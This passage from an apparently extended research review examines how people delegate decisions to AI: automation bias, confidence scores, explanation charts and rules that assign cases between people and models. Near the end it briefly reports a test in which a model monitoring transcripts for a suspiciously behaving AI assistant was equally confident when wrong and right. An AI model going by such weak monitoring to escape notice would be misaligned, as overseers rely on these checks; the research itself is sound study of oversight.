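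On these figures, the extra delegation would include some new overreliance and about as much corrected underreliance under the outcome test. Under the expectation test, it would hardly matter who answered the extra images, because people and the AI were about equally likely to be right on them. Guo and colleagues criticise the outcome test partly because it treats such near-ties like serious misjudgments. The differences in effectiveness are small enough to be due to chance, so this is only the most likely reading. Participants classified every image before choosing whether to delegate, so the researchers could check this reading by comparing people's accuracy with the AI's on the delegated images in each group.

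### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias concerns how people reach a decision, so counting delegated cases cannot establish it either. Psychologists who study it distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

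*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students performed simulated flights in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the plane passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

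| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid did better overall than those without it. They made about six more errors on the 12 events where the aid failed, but they got 11 more of the other events right. The published article's abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of those 12 events but not overall. The mistakes people made with the aid still count as a bias because correct information was on the screen, and they could have used the aid's prompts and checked the gauges too.

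On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors. It implies excessive trust, and so encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause.

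Skitka then tested whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it and dismiss it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer indicated one engine and the gauges indicated the other, and the students were told how often each source was right. They showed no general preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator made commission errors because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they checked and believed the computer anyway. The evidence is indirect, since these students made imaginary choices with all the information in front of them and had no target to keep centred.

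This result is encouraging for confidence scores, because people who know how reliable each source is can compare them sensibly. But the students had a figure for both sources, whereas a person deciding whether to delegate usually sees one only for the AI and has to estimate her own reliability.

A related problem is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and isn't cured by simple practice. They see the two problems as overlapping because both depend on where people direct their attention. An omission error in the flight simulator could be described as either. Participants in the census task had one case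 in front of them and nothing else to do, so complacency was less likely than it would be for a loan officer with forty files waiting.

Working with a colleague may not reduce these errors. When Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students who flew alone. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of a possible six, but did not reduce omission errors.

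### Automation bias with newer AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions. In one study it cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the chatbot's opinions in both their writing and their beliefs. In another, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. A loss of skill like this would complicate the expectation test, because someone who gets worse at a task by delegating it will have better reason to delegate it later.

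*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants. They checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

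People who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong suggestions, as the Safety Report says, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people more willing to accept whatever the AI suggested, which is more overreliance by the outcome test, but it did not make their decisions worse overall.

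Attitudes had a clearer link to accuracy. People who viewed AI more favourably were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and they had measured them for fewer than half the participants. No one did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made on their own. Some errors were also hard to spot. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

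Automation bias may also be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four others. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The survey suggests that many participants had little incentive to review the AI's recommendations. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but the bonus was only 75 pence. Experts also know more, so knowledge may explain the contrast as much as motivation does.

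### What carries over when the answer is hidden

A commission error requires an instruction. In the simulator, the aid's instruction was to press a button when the gauges showed that people shouldn't. A confidence score of 90% does not recommend an answer, so no fact about the man in the census table can directly contradict it. The table might still give a participant reason to doubt the score. If it listed him as working 400 hours a week, she would know that somebody had mistyped the number and that the model might have based its answer on it. Delegating the case anyway because of the high score would be close to a commission error.

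Omission errors apply more easily to this kind of delegation. People in the simulator missed events because they relied on the aid to warn them. Someone who regularly sees confidence scores may likewise come to rely on low scores as warnings, and delegate high-scoring cases on the score alone instead of examining them.

This isn't always a mistake. If she would have delegated the case even after studying it, she has only saved time. It is harmful when a closer look would have led her to keep a case she could judge better than the AI, such as the one with the mistyped number.

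Neither main experiment could show automation bias directly, because people answered each case before seeing its score. People who expected a score might still have put less effort into their answers. If so, they should have answered faster or less accurately than people in the groups without scores. But this would be a weaker effect than skipping the case altogether. The follow-up by Taudien and colleagues is a better test of automation bias because people saw the score before answering.

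A direct test would show the score first and hide each fact about the case behind a button, so that the experimenters could record which facts people looked at before deciding. Some cases would have a high score despite an obvious sign that the AI was likely to fail, such as the mistyped hours. As in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people would then answer all the cases themselves, including those they had delegated, to show whether they or the AI would have been right.

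If the score led people to open fewer facts, and raised delegation as much on the misleading cases as on ordinary ones with the same score, people would have relied on it instead of examining the facts, and their decisions would have been less accurate. If they opened the facts and later remembered the mistyped number, but still delegated, they would have seen the evidence and dismissed it. If they opened fewer facts but still decided the misleading cases themselves, the score would have saved them effort without doing harm.

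### When people delegate too little

More delegation may also correct an existing error. In one of Fügener and colleagues' image experiments, for example, most participants would have done much better by delegating every image. Participants in the census task would count as underrelying on the AI at every level of confidence under the expectation test.

The extra delegation in the census task occurred on cases where the model was more than 80% confident. Suppose that on its most confident cases the model is right 95% of the time and a participant is right 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. For every 100 of these cases she delegates, she gains about 14 right answers and loses about four. Those four would count as overreliance under the outcome test, but delegating was still the better choice unless she valued deciding for herself more than ten points of accuracy. These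 figures are averages, and some participants may have been better than the model on particular cases.

Experienced people make both errors. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues recorded 387 choices about whether to mute an AI agent or let it answer for the team. There were 16 agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Besides the 73% of mutings that came too late, 18% came too early and only 9% at the best moment. The early mutings were further off, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. Gor and colleagues conclude that overreliance was more frequent but underreliance more severe. (They also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which cannot be right if only 18% were early and by that amount.)

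However, they calculated the best moment to mute an agent using complete knowledge of the questions and of how each agent would behave, which makes this a demanding test of outcomes. A team that had never seen an agent fail had little reason to mute it, so many of the late mutings may have been sensible given what the players knew. Eight of the nine teams earned more points than they would have by leaving their agents on, and those eight achieved 79% of the largest possible gain.

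When teams could see the AI's suggestions, they rarely relied on it too little or too much, though underreliance was more common. When a team was wrong and the AI was right, the team failed to adopt the AI's answer 3.9% of the time. When a team was right and the AI was wrong, the team switched to the AI's answer 1.7% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the muting figures, which concern when to silence an agent for the rest of a game. But they fit the earlier evidence that seeing an answer protects people from the AI's mistakes.

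People may also be reluctant to hand over full control, even to an AI they trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students, most of them in computer science, inspected an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI and said how they would handle a similar task in future. In 58.7% of the 392 choices, they said they would use the AI but check its output. They would reject its help in 29.1% and delegate fully in 12.2%.

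When a student's trust was one point higher than usual on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But even at the highest level of trust, students chose full delegation only 27 times out of 64 and otherwise preferred to check. They became somewhat more willing to delegate as the session went on, without a matching rise in trust.

The students never actually handed anything over, and checking had no downside for them, so they may have chosen it more often than they would at work. Their choices also had no effect on accuracy, so neither test shows whether they wanted to delegate too much or too little. But checking was popular, which suggests one reason why delegation was low in the hidden-answer experiments. Participants there had to accept the AI's answer unseen or keep their own, and some who kept a case might have preferred to let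 the AI answer and then check its answer.

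## Which designs improve what people delegate, and not only how much?

People delegate better when a design helps them see where their own judgment is weak. However, the clearest gains over an AI working alone have come from having a rule rather than the person assign the cases. Adjusting the confidence score has achieved less.

A confidence score shows how likely the AI is to be right, but not how likely the person is to be right without it. This may be why, in the experiment by Taudien and colleagues, the score did little to make delegation more effective unless it was combined with outcome feedback.

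Scores and feedback work better together because a person can use the scores to sort the feedback. Suppose she gets feedback on 100 cases, and the AI was right on 75. Without scores, she learns only that average. If half the cases were scored 90% and half 60%, she can see that the AI was right on 45 of the first group and 30 of the second. If the feedback also covers her own answers, and she was right on 35 in each group, she can tell that she should delegate cases scored 90% and keep those scored 60%. Few people would keep this tally in their heads, but a program could show the AI's record and hers beside each new score. The main drawback is that somebody has to find out the right answers.

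### Explaining how the AI reasons

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on a way to help people judge their own ability better without feedback. Professionals chose case by case whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, whose prediction stayed hidden. They had to predict every case later, so delegating saved no work. Before they started, half saw charts of how each fact about a case usually affected the AI's predictions, such as how the predicted price of a flat rose with its living space. The charts didn't explain any of the cases they would decide, and participants saw neither confidence scores nor the AI's accuracy.

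In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats. Agents who saw no charts expected to come within 10% of the price 54% of the time, while those who saw them expected 44%. Both groups were far too confident, coming that close only 11% and 14% of the time, respectively. When agents could see a flat's details before choosing, the charts raised delegation from 41% to 54%. The average error of the final predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

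Delegating more explains only about a third of this improvement. If the average errors on kept and delegated flats had stayed the same, the higher delegation rate would have brought the overall average down to about €290,000. But the agents' average error on the flats they kept also fell, from €478,000 to €290,000. They probably got better at choosing which flats to keep rather than at pricing them, because the charts made no difference on flats they had chosen to keep before seeing any details. The gain on kept flats is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly €36,000 to €318,000. The agents would have done better by delegating everything, since the AI's average error was €114,000.

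In the second experiment, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. The charts raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1% and the accuracy of the final predictions from 63.2% to 66.0% (p = .042). The researchers also asked people how confident they were about each loan and compared their answers with the accuracy of an earlier group that had worked without AI.

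| Loans | Accuracy without AI | Confidence without charts | Confidence with charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier for people | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

The charts lowered confidence more on the harder loans, which should help people delegate the right ones. But the difference in confidence between harder and easier loans grew only from 2.3 to 5.2 points, while the difference in accuracy was 34 points. On the easier loans, people were already underconfident, and the charts lowered their confidence further. The charts mostly lowered confidence overall, which helps people who overrate themselves but could lead others to delegate cases they should keep.

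Confidence fell mainly among people who found that the AI reasoned differently from them. An estate agent who sees that the AI relies heavily on something she has ignored may start to doubt her own method. The researchers warn that if the AI has learned a misleading pattern, the same difference could make people doubt themselves when they are right.

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly in either experiment. In terms of the threshold rule, the charts lowered *s* and left *c* about the same. The researchers also argue that people delegate mainly because they feel unable to do a task, rather than because they think the AI would do it better. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues counts against this, because beliefs about the AI predicted delegation at least as strongly as self-confidence did.

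With this design, the whole session took the estate agents only about 12 minutes, and nobody had to tell them any right answers before they chose.

Explaining a particular answer is riskier. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which an AI explained its skin diagnoses in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern. Such an explanation would also reveal a hidden answer, whereas charts of the AI's general reasoning need not.

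### Teaching people what each side does well

A more direct approach is to tell people what they and the AI are each good at. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) found that adding an AI's uncertainty to its recommendations improved neither people's decisions nor their understanding of the AI. When the researchers also gave people guidance about human and AI abilities, they correctly relied on themselves significantly more often, and the combined performance of human and AI improved somewhat.

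Participants could see the AI's recommendations, so this tested advice-taking. The guidance may have helped them judge particular recommendations, which they couldn't do if the answers were hidden. But the result agrees with the hidden-answer experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, where information about both the task and the AI clearly improved decisions and neither kind did so alone. Before anyone can give such guidance, somebody has to measure what people and the AI do well, and measure it again whenever the AI changes.

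### Fitting the score to the person's own confidence

A designer could also change the score itself. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied whether even a calibrated score can mislead people if it fits badly with their own confidence. The two kinds of confidence are aligned if an outcome never becomes less likely as the person and the AI both become surer of it. The alignment error is the largest violation of this rule:

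max [P(outcome | *a*, *h*) − P(outcome | *a*′, *h*′)], with *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′,

where *a* and *a*′ are levels of the AI's confidence in the outcome and *h* and *h*′ are levels of the person's.

Suppose a player is guessing whether cards are red, and the AI's confidence in red is 60% in two equally common kinds of round. In the first kind, she thinks red is 40% likely, but it comes up 75% of the time. In the second, she thinks it is 70% likely, but it comes up 45% of the time. The AI is calibrated, because red comes up in 60% of these rounds overall, but the alignment error is 30 points. She would do best to guess red in the first kind and black in the second, but no sensible player would guess red when she thought it unlikely and black when she thought it likely.

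The researchers tested this idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by making some cards more likely to appear among the 21. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups had seen different selections of cards, so the gap doesn't show what a designer could gain by changing only the AI's probability.

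A fourth group provides a fairer test because it saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI's probabilities adjusted. The researchers used games played by 302 other people to make these probabilities accurate at each level of the players' own confidence, as well as on average. This reduced the alignment error from 20 points to 12, and players finished with the best guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence that the adjustment helped was strong for rounds where the player's first guess was already the best one, but the odds that it helped in other rounds were only 2.6 to 1. The adjustment may therefore have worked mostly by giving players less reason to abandon good guesses.

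That is a small gain from the data of 302 people, though Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect more data or a finer adjustment to increase it. The game also tested how people used the AI's advice, because the display showed which colour the AI favoured.

When the AI's answer is hidden, the equivalent would be a confidence score that is accurate at each level of the person's self-confidence. Suppose that when an AI's score is 80%, it is right 90% of the time if the person feels sure and 70% of the time if she doesn't, because the same cases are hard for both. Instead of 80%, she would see 90% or 70%, depending on how sure she had said she was. This could have helped in the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, where the AI probably did much worse than usual on the images people felt unsure about.

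### Letting a rule assign the cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the best way to divide cases between people and AI without asking people to choose. They use "delegate" to mean that a system sends a case to a person, whereas in research on hidden answers it means that a person hands a case to the AI.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o that it was true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI.

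But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following it.

Agarwal and colleagues found two reasons for this. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true.

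The first problem did more damage, mainly because people were overconfident in what they knew or had found themselves. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The reduced effort made people's own information slightly worse when the AI rated a statement as probably false, but hardly affected it overall.

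By contrast, an earlier study found that radiologists trusted the AI too little but were not overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* are a counterexample, because they expected to be accurate about five times as often as they were.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants worked under five arrangements. The table also includes the AI working alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.

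| Who decided | What people saw from the AI | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | Exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI | Not applicable | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

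In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. People who could see the AI's probability decided the remaining statements, about 45%. This arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and took less than half as much human time.

Once the rule had given the right cases to the AI, showing people its probability on the remaining, uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .44). This is encouraging for systems that keep the AI's answers hidden, although participants here never chose which cases to delegate.

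People contribute less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their first-stage results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of statements between people and the model would still give people about 14% of them, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's probability in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as participants responded to the same probabilities from GPT-4o in 2024.

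### What changes when people no longer choose

Agarwal and colleagues' rule gives each case to the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right, as a person would if she followed the threshold rule and placed no value on control. But it uses people's measured accuracy instead of their confidence, so overconfidence can't distort the choice. It also assigns cases without first asking people for their views, so nobody can keep a case by overstating her certainty, as some people may have done in the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues. Even an ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and people's would have reached only 75.3% accuracy.

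A rule based only on the AI's confidence can miss something a person would notice, such as the mistyped working hours in the earlier census example. It also applies equally to specialists and beginners unless the designer sets separate thresholds. Separate thresholds would have made little difference in the fact-checking task, but those participants were ordinary members of the public using the same search engine. Such thresholds could matter far more in a hospital where some doctors are much better than the AI at reading a certain kind of scan.

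Setting the thresholds requires cases with known answers, to measure how accurate both people and the AI are. Someone also has to keep checking the cases the AI decides, because if the AI becomes overconfident, the rule will give it too many cases and no user will be looking at them.

Responsibility also moves from the user to the designer. A loan officer who has no choice about delegating can't overrely on an AI that way, but the designer can still cause overreliance by setting the thresholds badly. A company that earns money from each automated case would have a reason to automate too many. People who value control also lose it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may want people to make some final decisions, and the 2.6-point difference in their experiment is an estimate of how much accuracy would be lost as a result.

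One compromise would be to let people override the rule. The loan officer could then take back the case with the mistyped number, but she could also take back cases she mistakenly thinks she would judge better.

### Flagging the uncertain parts of a task

A rule can also assign parts of a case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had the language model GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into about nine subtasks each. The model answered every subtask and stated its confidence, and a person also had to answer any subtask where that confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into one. About a fifth of the subtasks went to people, or roughly two per question.

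The researchers used this method only on the questions where the model was least confident, and otherwise mostly kept the model's answer. Across 952 test questions, the best version was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of about three correct answers. Giving people the whole uncertain questions to answer without AI help did just as well, at 69.3%. The study was far too small to detect differences like these reliably.

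People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy by that many percentage points over the model alone. The model's confidence was too unreliable to identify those questions.

Some of the reported gains are also weak evidence that human input helped. On questions about long reading passages, the method was 25 points more accurate than people working without help. But only 0.5% of those subtasks went to people, and the method's accuracy was exactly the same as the model's own.

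The subtask method did worst on 17 questions that asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model alone got 14 right, but the subtask method got none. It had divided the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, so nobody was asked about the assistant's behaviour. On the other 105 low-confidence test questions, the subtask method got 36 right and the model alone got 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

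This was probably another test of advice-taking. Xu and colleagues write in their results that people answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but they describe an interface that showed those answers. Even with the answers hidden, no confidence threshold could have picked out the transcripts that needed a person, because across all 306 transcripts the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.
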